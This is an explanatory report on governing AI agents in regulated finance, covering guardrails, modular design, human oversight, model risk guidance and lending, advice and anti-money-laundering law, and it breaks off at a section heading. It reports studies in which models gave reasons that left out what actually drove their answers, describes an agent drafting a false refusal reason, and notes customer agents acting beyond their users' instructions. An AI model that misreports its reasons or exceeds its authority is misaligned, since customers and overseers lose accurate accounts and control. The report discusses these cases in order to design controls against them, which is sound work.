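# Guardrails and Modular Design for AI Agents in Regulated Financial Decisions

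## What are AI agents, guardrails and specialist modules in finance?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through software tools. A language model takes in text and produces text. In an agent, some of the text it produces instructs other software to do things such as look up an account, run a calculation or send a payment. Banks, insurers and investment firms use agents mostly for office work and to support their staff. They are still working out how far to use agents in decisions that financial law governs, such as granting credit, reporting suspicious transactions and placing trades. Guardrails are the rules and mechanisms that limit what an agent may see, decide or do. Many designs also divide the work among modules, which are parts that a firm can specify, test and grant permissions to separately.

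### One loan application, step by step

Suppose a bakery asks its bank for £40,000 to replace an oven, and the bank hands the application to an agent. Staff have set the agent the goal of checking whether the application meets the bank's lending policy and, if it does, drafting an offer. The agent's program sends the language model that goal, the application form and a list of tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query, a calculator or a payment instruction. The model replies with a first step, such as requesting the last twelve months of account statements. The program runs the query and returns the statements to the model, which uses them to choose the next step. If they show a large deposit from an unfamiliar company, the next step may be to search for a matching invoice, even though no programmer wrote that search into the software.

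The agent also needs memory, a store of what it has gathered and concluded so far, so that it can resume when the bakery uploads a missing tax return two days later. An orchestrator decides which module acts next and passes work between modules. It sends the statements to a module that extracts the figures, the figures to a calculator, and the answer to a module that drafts letters. The result is a draft offer, a refusal or a file for a loan officer. The run also produces a trajectory, which is the full sequence of states, tool calls, approvals and outputs.

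*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reduces an agent to four capacities: perception, reasoning, action and memory. It traces software agents back to well before language models, which added reasoning in ordinary language. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, focuses more on the orchestrator. Changing which modules act, in what order and on what information can change the financial outcome even when the underlying model stays the same, so a bank's approval of the model does not cover the whole system.

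The credit-scoring models that banks have used for years are much simpler than agents. They take a fixed set of facts about the applicant, *x*, and return a number, *p* = *f*(*x*), such as the estimated probability of default. They don't take actions such as requesting an invoice or sending a letter. A separate lending rule, such as "decline if *p* is above 0.08", turns the number into an outcome. Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025) note in *The Next Wave Arrives*, a market study for the US non-profit FinRegLab, that these models generally stay fixed until their developers update them, and that the same inputs produce the same outputs each time. Language models sample from a probability distribution, so an agent built on one may word its findings differently or take different steps if it receives the same application twice.

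The difference matters most when somebody asks about an old decision. In an experiment on credit data from the scoring company FICO, Han found that a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold. An auditor with only the new model could not have reproduced the earlier refusal. For a scoring model, the bank can solve this by keeping the old version and the applicant's data. For an agent, it would also need every tool's response and the version of the language model used that day, and an outside provider often controls that model and updates it on its own schedule.

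An agent can call a scoring model as one of its tools, so the bakery's application may well pass through both.

### Making, recommending and preparing a decision

How much authority the bank has given the agent depends on what the agent's output is used for. Han distinguishes four levels of autonomy, three of which correspond to preparing the evidence for a decision, recommending a decision and making the decision.

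| Work | Prepares the evidence | Recommends | Makes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Retrieves credit data | Proposes loan terms | Approves, denies or prices the loan |
| Money-laundering alerts | Retrieves evidence | Proposes what to do with the alert | Monitors accounts and acts |
| Trading | Retrieves market data | Proposes trades | Executes trades and adapts them |

At Han's remaining level, acting with approval, a person makes the decision and the agent then carries it out, for example by issuing loan terms that an underwriter has approved.

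In Han's view, a credit agent that only summarises the applicant's file leaves the lending decision to the human reviewer, and the bank needs less evidence about how the agent works than if the agent could refuse the loan. This correctly describes who has formal authority but understates the agent's influence. Suppose a bakery's revenue fell for three months because its oven had broken down, and the explanation is in an email on page 31 of the file. The agent's one-page summary includes the fall in revenue but omits the email. The loan officer, who used to read the whole file and now reads only the summary, declines the loan but might have approved it after seeing the email.

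An omission is harder for the officer to dispute than a recommendation because it leaves nothing on the page. Ranking has a similar effect. If an agent sorts a thousand money-laundering alerts by urgency and investigators have time for only two hundred, the ranking determines which eight hundred go unreviewed. Even when an agent is labelled "decision support", how much its preparation determines the outcome depends on whether the person has time to open the original documents, does so, and has any source of information besides the agent.

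### Three kinds of guardrail, and two places for a person

A scope limit states which tasks, data, customers, amounts and actions an agent is approved for. The bakery's bank might limit its agent to loans of up to £50,000 for existing business customers, with access to only the applicant's own accounts. Constraints on actions apply when the agent attempts something. The payment tool might reject any transfer that lacks a recorded approval, or ordinary code might recalculate whether the bakery can afford the repayments and block the offer if it cannot. Such code is a deterministic check, which always gives the same result for the same input. Escalation rules specify which cases the agent must pass to a person with authority to decide them, such as those where the tax return contradicts the bank statements.

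A bank needs the scope limit, the software constraint and the escalation rule because each covers a gap left by the others. If the bakery asks for £60,000, the request falls outside the agent's scope limit, but the agent could still make an offer if that limit existed only in a policy document. A constraint in the software blocks the offer. Without an escalation rule, the application would then sit in a queue and the bakery would hear nothing. Limits should be tighter when the stakes are higher, which is why many firms sort uses into risk tiers. All uses in a tier must meet the same strength of controls.

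Software developers often use "guardrail" more narrowly, to mean a filter on the text that enters or leaves a model. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, includes guardrails of this kind, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists enforcement at the level of actions among the things the deploying firm must add. A bank whose supplier promises guardrails should ask whether they filter text or restrict the agent's actions.

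A person can oversee the agent in two ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect, so the bakery receives no offer until an underwriter has agreed to it. Quick and colleagues report that OpenAI built its ChatGPT Agent this way in 2025, so that a purchase needed the user's approval. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person monitors it and has the power and practical ability to intervene. A supervisor who sees a payment only after the money has gone lacks that practical ability. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, warned in June 2026 that risks from autonomous agents can emerge very quickly and that people may find an agent's actions difficult or impossible to reverse, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026).

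### Modules need not be agents

A module is a part of a system that is specified, tested and given permissions separately from the rest. It can be ordinary software or a specialist agent, which is an agent restricted to one kind of task and given only the data and tools that task needs. People often confuse modules with specialist agents and take "modular" to mean a team of agents that communicate with one another.

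The bakery's bank could build a modular system with a single agent, which would read the documents and draft the letter. The scoring model, the affordability calculator, the check against lending policy and the payment system would be separate conventional software, each with its own tests and access rights. The bank could then replace the calculator without changing the agent. It could also use one specialist agent to read tax returns, another to look for signs of fraud and a third to write to the customer. The system would be modular either way, but the extra division may or may not make it easier to govern.

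Conventional software does a large share of the work in finance. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) lists market interpretation and the first sorting of anomalies as plausible tasks for agents, but argues that deterministic services remain essential for executing trades, keeping portfolio accounts, running regulatory checks and updating records. It predicts a hybrid, with agents layered above reliable transaction systems. A multi-agent system can in principle contain hundreds or thousands of agents, but Quick and colleagues found that some financial firms in 2025 were starting with fairly self-contained agents for narrow tasks.

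### The controls banks already have

Banks have long supervised models, clerks and traders, and much of the debate about agents concerns how far the existing controls can apply to agents. Model risk management is a bank's practice of inventorying, validating, monitoring and challenging the models it relies on. Validation tests whether a model performs as expected, usually before its first use, and includes comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes. Effective challenge is critical review by experts with enough independence and authority to force changes.

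In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. This definition leaves out simple arithmetic and purely rule-based software. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and rapidly evolving, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their general risk management. In the bakery's case, then, only the credit-scoring model clearly falls under the guidance. The agent that fetches the score and writes it up does not, but a bank can still validate and challenge the agent in the same way.

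The lines of defence determine who does the challenging. The first line is the business that owns the risk, here the lending department that runs the agent and answers for its loans. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who set standards and challenge the first line's work. Internal audit is the third. The Federal Reserve describes the auditors' role as judging whether model risk management is rigorous and effective, without repeating the validation themselves. Agents can blur the split between the first and second lines. When a compliance department builds its own agent to sift money-laundering alerts, the people who would normally challenge such a system own it, so the bank has to find someone else to challenge it.

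Another old control, which bankers call "maker-checker" or the "four-eyes principle", requires one person to prepare a transaction and another to approve it, so that a mistake has to get past two people and a theft needs an accomplice. If an agent prepares the transaction and a person approves it, the control still works, provided the person actually checks the transaction. If agents do both jobs using the same language model and the same documents, the approving agent may simply repeat the first agent's error.

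In non-binding proposals published in June, the Financial Stability Board suggests that firms adapt their human resources processes to treat agents as "synthetic employees", as quoted by PYMNTS. The comparison with staff works for access rights and records of who did what, but less well for deterrence, because an agent cannot be fired or prosecuted.

### What financial firms use agents for in 2026

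Some of the most detailed official figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire with its detailed questions on agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report several kinds of use:

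- 80% used agents for decision support.
- 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

The most common were coding agents and agents for general office productivity. About 16% of firms used agents to send automated messages to customers. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

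The headline 80% can include systems that only give advice. Quick and colleagues had already noticed firms applying the word "agent" to chatbots and assistants that cannot act on anyone's behalf. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, also recommend caution about claims of AI adoption because "agent" has no clear definition. The 46% with agents that execute actions is probably the better guide to how many of these firms run agents in the full sense.

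The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) separates pilots from live use more clearly. It draws on a global survey of 352 financial firms, as well as AI vendors and regulators. Of the financial firms, 52% were adopting agentic AI, including 29% that were only piloting it and 23% that had reached the more mature stages the report calls "scaling" and "transforming". Adoption was higher among financial technology companies (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%). Across all types of AI, four of the five most common uses were in the back office.

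The evidence from the United States looks similar but is less detailed. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, approved of banks' "measured approach" to generative and agentic AI and found that they used it mainly for productivity and customer experience. Live systems do exist in more sensitive areas. techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026) insists that the British deployments it documents, including agents that detect fraud in real time in contact centres, have moved past pilots into production. techUK is a technology trade association and chose its own examples, so the report shows that such systems are running but gives little indication of how common they are.

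Trading is still the clearest case in which financial firms withhold autonomy from AI. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article relaying November reporting by the Financial Times.

All the survey figures are self-reported, and some firms may not know the answers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes many institutions as struggling to state consistently which agents they have in production, what those agents are allowed to do and how they are contained. In the UK survey, 94% of the full respondents had a firm-wide AI policy or set of standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems.

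## Which legal duties apply when an agent makes or supports a decision?

Financial law mostly places duties on the firm that makes a decision, whatever mix of staff and software produced it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published for its examiners in November. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for all AI.) In the OCC's view, AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, but its complexity and speed may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach. A bank that uses an agent therefore has to turn each duty into something the system can do.

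### Refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to be able to give a refused applicant specific reasons. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer-rights group, notes that the Act covers business as well as consumer credit. Suppose the bakery is in Ohio and asks for $50,000. Its bank must tell it the decision within 30 days of receiving the completed application. If the bank refuses and the bakery's yearly revenue is $1 million or less, the bank can either give its reasons with the decision or tell the bakery that it may ask for them.

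Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for denying credit must be the principal ones. It is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or missed a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

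Under the commentary, if an application failed on its score, the reasons given must come from the factors in the score. If it failed in a loan officer's judgement, they must come from the parts of the file the officer actually reviewed. An agent's run can include both a score and a reading of the file, so the system has to record the step at which the application failed.

The Act also forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, religion, sex, marital status and age. Until this year Regulation B recognised two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient business need. For instance, an agent that marks down applicants for gaps in their earnings could disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave.

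The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised a rule on 22 April 2026 that removes disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments and that most commenters opposed the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

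A lender that stopped testing its agent for unequal outcomes would be taking a legal risk. The Act protects lenders that rely in good faith on a CFPB rule that a court later strikes down, but this protection doesn't cover claims under other laws. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. States also have their own laws. In September, Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature had passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement as federal regulators withdraw.

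Intentional discrimination remains unlawful everywhere in the US. A language model can infer an applicant's likely ethnicity from a surname or neighbourhood even if the bank has removed the ethnicity field, and it is unclear how a court would look for intent in a refusal that results from such an inference. The bank can still test for the problem by running the same file with different names and addresses and comparing the decisions, and by separately comparing approval rates between groups. The agent should have no access to protected characteristics, so the bank needs a separate team or module with permission to use them for testing.

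### The records behind one refusal

Suppose the Ohio bakery's application goes through the following steps. A scoring model estimates a 6% chance of default, which is within the bank's limit of 8%. An agent reads the accounts and finds $27,000 a year available for loan payments. The bakery already pays $13,000 a year on an earlier loan and the new one would cost $12,000. A calculator divides the available cash by the total payments:

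27,000 ÷ (13,000 + 12,000) = 1.08

The bank's lending policy requires at least 1.25, so the application fails the policy check and the bank declines it. The agent then drafts a letter giving the reason as "limited time in business". That reason is false, because no step in the process tested the age of the business. It is plausible, though, since the bakery opened in 2023, and refusal letters often give this reason.

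To catch that error, and to answer the bakery if it complains, the bank needs more than a copy of the letter.

| Record | What the bank can establish from it |
|---|---|
| Application and documents, as received | Which facts the bank had when it decided |
| Every tool call and the full response | What the agent retrieved and what it never opened |
| Each extracted figure, with its page in the source | Whether $27,000 is correct |
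| Versions of the language model, instructions, scoring model and lending policy | Which rules applied that day |
| Result and threshold of every check | Where the application failed |
| Changes by staff, with their reasons | Whether a person's reason replaced the software's |
| The letter and the reason codes behind it | Whether the stated reason matches the failed check |

The bank can use these records to generate the reasons from the failed checks, leaving only the wording to the agent. Each failed check has a code, such as "cash flow too low for loan payments". A deterministic check blocks any letter that contains a reason without a matching code or omits the code for a principal reason.

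The letter can accurately state the reason for the refusal even if the refusal was a mistake. If the agent missed a second bank account holding another $6,000 a year of available cash, the true ratio is 33,000 ÷ 25,000 = 1.32 and the bakery qualifies. Insufficient cash flow was still the reason for the refusal, but the cash flow figure was wrong, and only the page references would show the error.

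Regulation B generally requires a lender to keep application records for 25 months after notifying a consumer of its decision, and for 12 months after notifying a small business. Applicants have up to five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a bank that deletes the record of its agent's steps after a year could later have to defend a refusal it can no longer reconstruct.

### Testing whether the explanation is the real reason

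The bakery's case is fairly easy because ordinary code applied the decisive rule. If a language model weighs the whole file and recommends "decline", there is no failed check to compare with the letter. Asking the model for its reasons only produces more generated text, which may not describe what determined the recommendation.

Experiments give good reason to distrust a model's explanation of its own answer, because a fluent explanation can omit the actual cause. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their written reasoning justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints into questions and examined the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek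 R1 in 39%. Those models are now old and quiz questions differ greatly from loan files, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current credit agent would omit the cause of its decision.

A bank can test an explanation by changing the stated reason and running the case again. Since a language model's output varies, it needs many runs of each version:

effect = share of runs refused with the original file − share refused with the changed file

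Suppose the agent refuses the original file in 18 of 20 runs and gives "falling revenue" as its explanation. When the bank changes the file to show steady revenue, the agent still refuses it in 17 of 20 runs, an effect of only 0.05. The bank then restores the fall in revenue and deletes a note that the owner once disputed a bank charge. The agent now refuses the file in only 4 of 20 runs, an effect of 0.7. The note about the dispute caused most of the refusals, but the agent's explanation didn't mention it.

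The test has to use the same model version as the original decision, and the changed file has to be consistent. If the tester edits revenue on the application form but leaves the bank statements unchanged, the agent may refuse because the documents now disagree. The tester also has to change facts together as well as one at a time, because a refusal can have two reasons that are each sufficient. If the bakery fails both the cash-flow rule and the default limit, correcting only one leaves the refusal in place, so changing one fact at a time would wrongly suggest that neither caused it.

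Even a careful test covers only the facts that someone thought to change. This is a strong reason to have ordinary code apply the final rule wherever the lending policy allows it, and to use the language model to gather and check facts.

### When a supporting score counts as the decision

European law applies to some systems that only advise. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives refusing credit online as one example. A firm may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

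Article 22 can still apply when a loan officer signs the refusal, following the EU Court of Justice's December 2023 judgment in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). A German bank had refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline, withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

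The court found that the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA's software had produced the score automatically. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the bank to refuse, so the score significantly affected the applicant. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's final act counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the score worked.

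A decision probably still falls under Article 22 when a bank's own agent makes the recommendation and a loan officer approves whatever it recommends. The court's main concern was how far the outcome depended on the automated step, and moving that step in-house doesn't change this dependence. The argument about the gap is weaker here, though, because one company holds both the recommendation and the decision.

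The court set no percentage for "draws strongly". A high rate of agreement between the officer and the agent is a warning sign, but a careful officer would also often agree with an accurate agent. The system should log the agent's recommendation and the officer's decision separately, along with which documents the officer opened and why any decision differed from the recommendation. Experiments need to test whether such reviewers add real judgement. The system must also be able to reopen a contested case, accept new evidence and send the case to someone with authority to reverse the refusal.

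In February 2025, the court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Showing how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

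For the bakery, such an explanation might be that the bank would have approved the loan with $31,250 of available cash instead of $27,000. US law does not require this much, since a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An agent system can calculate the $31,250 figure reliably only if it can rerun the original decision.

These rights belong to people, so they would cover a baker trading under her own name but not a limited company. Britain has loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, UK firms have had more freedom to automate significant decisions, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. Firms must still tell people about the decision and let them object, contest it and obtain human intervention. British law treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved,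 so a routine signature is also unlikely to exempt a firm from these duties.

### Creditworthiness under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The high-risk rules for lending were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted this year moved the date to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, which may happen soon if the agent is updated often.

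The supplier of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, and build in event logs and ways for people to oversee it. The bank that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months, and assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. Anyone significantly affected by the resulting decision can ask the bank for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

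The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but never a system that profiles people. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate somebody's economic situation. An agent that only sorts an applicant's documents by date could therefore qualify, but one that summarises them and notes "irregular income, possible repayment problem" probably could not, even if an officer makes every decision.

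### Investment advice

The main duty in lending is to explain a refusal, while a firm giving investment advice must know enough about the client before it recommends anything. The EU rules known as MiFID II require the firm to learn about a client's knowledge and experience, financial situation, capacity for losses, objectives and risk tolerance. It may recommend only investments that suit the client, and it must give retail clients a written statement of why the advice suits them. It also has a general duty to act honestly, fairly and in the client's best interests. The EU legislation addresses automation directly, stating that using an electronic system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for assessing suitability.

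In the US, the duty depends on the type of firm. Regulation Best Interest, adopted in 2019, requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation. Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty throughout the relationship. Both standards require the firm to consider costs and address its conflicts of interest.

A client may say she is comfortable with risk but need the money in eighteen months for a house deposit. An agent that considers only her comfort with risk may recommend shares. The agent system therefore needs required fields for the client's time horizon and ability to bear losses, and a check that blocks any recommendation while either field is empty or conflicts with the product. It also needs to record the alternatives it compared, their costs and what the firm would earn from each.

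An agent can give advice by accident. Explaining what a bond fund is counts as general information, but adding that a particular fund would suit the client's pension makes it a personal recommendation under EU law, with all the duties that follow. A firm that approves an agent only for general information has to check what the agent writes, because the change can happen within one sentence.

More cases may soon come from Britain, where NatWest, Lloyds and Starling said they were preparing to trial agents with retail customers. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports these plans and a warning from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that agents create new risks for such customers. Possible uses included adjusting portfolios as markets move. An agent that makes these adjustments at its own discretion must satisfy the suitability duty for each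 trade, and its orders must also pass the pre-trade controls required by market rules.

Loyalty is harder to judge when someone outside the firm pays for a recommendation. PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that New York regulators want to know who pays when AI assistants recommend credit cards and bank accounts. Cards and accounts aren't investments, so the duties of investment advisers don't determine which duties apply to these recommendations.

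### Who decides to report a suspicious transaction?

An American bank must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves certain crimes. It has 30 days from first detecting the relevant facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The law makes the bank responsible for the decision but doesn't require a particular person to make it. Most banks leave it to the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering compliance or to a committee. An agent that gathers evidence and drafts the report fits easily into this arrangement.

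In regulators' established view, the 30-day reporting period starts when a bank's review gives it reason to suspect a crime, and a software alert alone doesn't start it. An agent may complete much of that review within minutes of the alert. If the agent's file already contains the evidence for suspicion, a bank that leaves it in a queue for six weeks will struggle to argue that it had detected nothing. The system should record when the agent reached its conclusion and count the 30 days from then.

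UK law requires a person to decide whether to report a suspicion to the National Crime Agency. Staff pass their suspicions to a nominated officer, who must consider each one and make that decision. An officer who has reasonable grounds for suspicion and fails to report can go to prison for up to five years. An AI agent can't hold this post, and a nominated officer who let one decide would still face the penalty.

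Most alerts never get that far, however. An agent that closes an alert as harmless has in effect decided not to report it, and the officer never sees the case. US regulators confirmed in October 2025 that banks need not document a decision not to file. But a bank that lets an agent close alerts would be wise to record the evidence and reason for each closure anyway, because without them nobody can check a sample to find what the agent missed.

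The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, permits automated decisions but requires meaningful human intervention before a firm refuses a customer or ends the relationship. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. These rights don't cover reports of suspicion, which firms must keep secret.

In both the US and the UK, telling a customer about a report can be a crime, so a bank must consider secrecy when it divides its system into agents. Suppose one agent investigates the bakery's deposits, another writes to the bakery about its loan, and the two share a memory. If the second agent has been told to be open about reasons, it could mention the investigation in its letter. That agent should have no access to the investigation file, and the bank should test this by trying to extract the secret through ordinary customer questions.

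### The firm, its managers and its suppliers

When an agent breaks one of these duties, the regulator will normally pursue the firm, because the agent is not a legal person. In the UK, regulators can also pursue individuals. CeFPro, a network for financial risk professionals, reports that the FCA plans to apply its existing rules to agents. These rules include the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

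Under the senior managers regime, every senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaches a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can act against that manager only if it shows that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The head of lending is therefore not automatically responsible for every bad loan refusal, but needs evidence that he or she understood what the agent could do, set limits, read the monitoring reports and acted on them. Each approval of a new task or a higher loan limit should include a name and a date.

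A bank's duties to the customer change little when it buys the agent from a supplier. US regulators and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, hold a bank responsible for work it gives to third parties. Under Regulation B, a bank can't give "the model declined you" as its reason for a denial, whoever built the model. The bank needs a contract that gives it the factors behind each score, notice before a model changes and access to old versions. Without these terms, it can't produce the records in the bakery's table.

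A supplier can acquire duties of its own, as SCHUFA did when the court treated its score as a decision. Conversely, a bank takes on the supplier's obligations under the EU AI Act if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name.

Recovering money from the supplier depends mostly on the contract. The EU's revised product liability law, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data. It wouldn't help the bakery, because a wrongly refused loan is a purely financial loss. The banking trade body UK Finance (2025) has called for clarity on how existing liability rules apply, and for consideration of technology companies' share of the responsibility. Banks have an obvious interest in sharing liability, but UK Finance is right that one agent's flaw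 can spread through several others, which makes the source of an error hard to find.

### Losses caused by customers' own agents

Some of the agents in a bank's systems belong to customers and log in with their passwords to check balances, pay bills or move savings. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that major US banks had detected such agents in customers' accounts, and that some appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Many banks couldn't tell whether an agent's activity was what the customer wanted. Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, although its spokesperson said it had seen no rogue ones. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi also restricted them. Most banks had allowed, or were moving towards, read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not move money.

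The banks then rewrote their contracts. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, describes terms that Wells Fargo introduced on 24 November. The bank treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, has no duty to check the agent's authority, and holds the customer liable even when the agent goes beyond its instructions. A customer who withdraws an agent's permission must keep proof of the withdrawal, show it on request, and remain liable until the bank has been told. The bank defends these terms by saying that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside its systems, where it can't see the change. JPMorgan's terms also make customers bear the losses if they give agents access. Citi's terms hold the customer liable even if somebody hacks the agent, but they don't cover Citi's own agents.

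A contract can't override consumer law, as the Wells Fargo and JPMorgan terms acknowledge. Regulation E, which implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers, usually to $50 for a lost or stolen card if the consumer reports it within two business days. The Act also forbids contracts that waive these rights. The dispute therefore depends on whether the transfer was "unauthorised". A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave access to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. According to the official commentary, this holds even if the person exceeds the authority given, as when a relative borrows a card to buy groceries and buys a television.

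If an agent is like the relative, the customer bears the loss, and Wells Fargo's emphasis on notice follows the existing rule. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, warns that the limit on consumers' liability may not apply when agents are involved. But Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court might look to the company that runs the agent, but that is harder if the agent runs on the customer's own laptop. Citi's term is most open to challenge when an agent is hacked, because the customer never gave the thief access and so has a better case. Colliander notes that no court or regulator has yet decided whether an agent counts as an authorised intermediary.

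California is examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shift losses to customers who let AI agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Lawyers expect the wider dispute to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

Much of the argument is about missing evidence. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. Banks discussed this problem at an industry conference covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Sharing passwords makes it worse, because the bank then can't tell the agent from the customer. Each agent could instead have its own credential, with a spending limit and an expiry date that the customer sets through the bank. The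 bank could then reject a payment above the limit, the customer could cancel the credential in one place, and neither would need to prove afterwards what the customer had wanted.

The UK has no specific guidance on these losses either. The law firm Pinsent Masons thinks UK payment rules on consent and liability fit agents badly. Another law firm, Freshfields (2026), suggests that regulators might borrow from the rules on payments that fraudsters trick people into making. Under those rules, the customer's payment provider must usually refund the loss, up to £85,000, and then splits the cost equally with the provider that received the money. This would suit a case in which a criminal deceives the customer's agent. It fits less well when the agent books the wrong flight, because the airline is an honest recipient and its bank has done nothing to justify paying half the refund.

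## How much should an agent be allowed to do?

Financial law holds a firm responsible for its agent's decisions but seldom specifies how much the agent may do. Supervisors have begun to publish guidance on this, and most of it lets the firm set the limits.

### US model risk guidance leaves agents out

A US bank has to choose its own controls for limiting what an agent can do, because its regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk management, SR 26-2, excludes agents (see Section 1).

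A bank can still apply the Federal Reserve's method to agents. The Federal Reserve judges how material a model is by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output. An immaterial model may need little more than an entry in the inventory and some monitoring, while a material one warrants rigorous oversight. Under the guidance, any use beyond a model's original purpose also adds risk and may need fresh analysis. This is relevant to agents because staff can give an agent a new job just by typing a request.

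SR 26-2 isn't binding even for the models it covers. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The April changes also removed older guidance that banks might have relied on. SR 26-2 replaced a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, and the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) rescinded 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

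Keeping agents under the old guidance would also have left problems. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, contrasts networks of agents, in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input, with the 2011 guidance, under which each model had a named owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds.

### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

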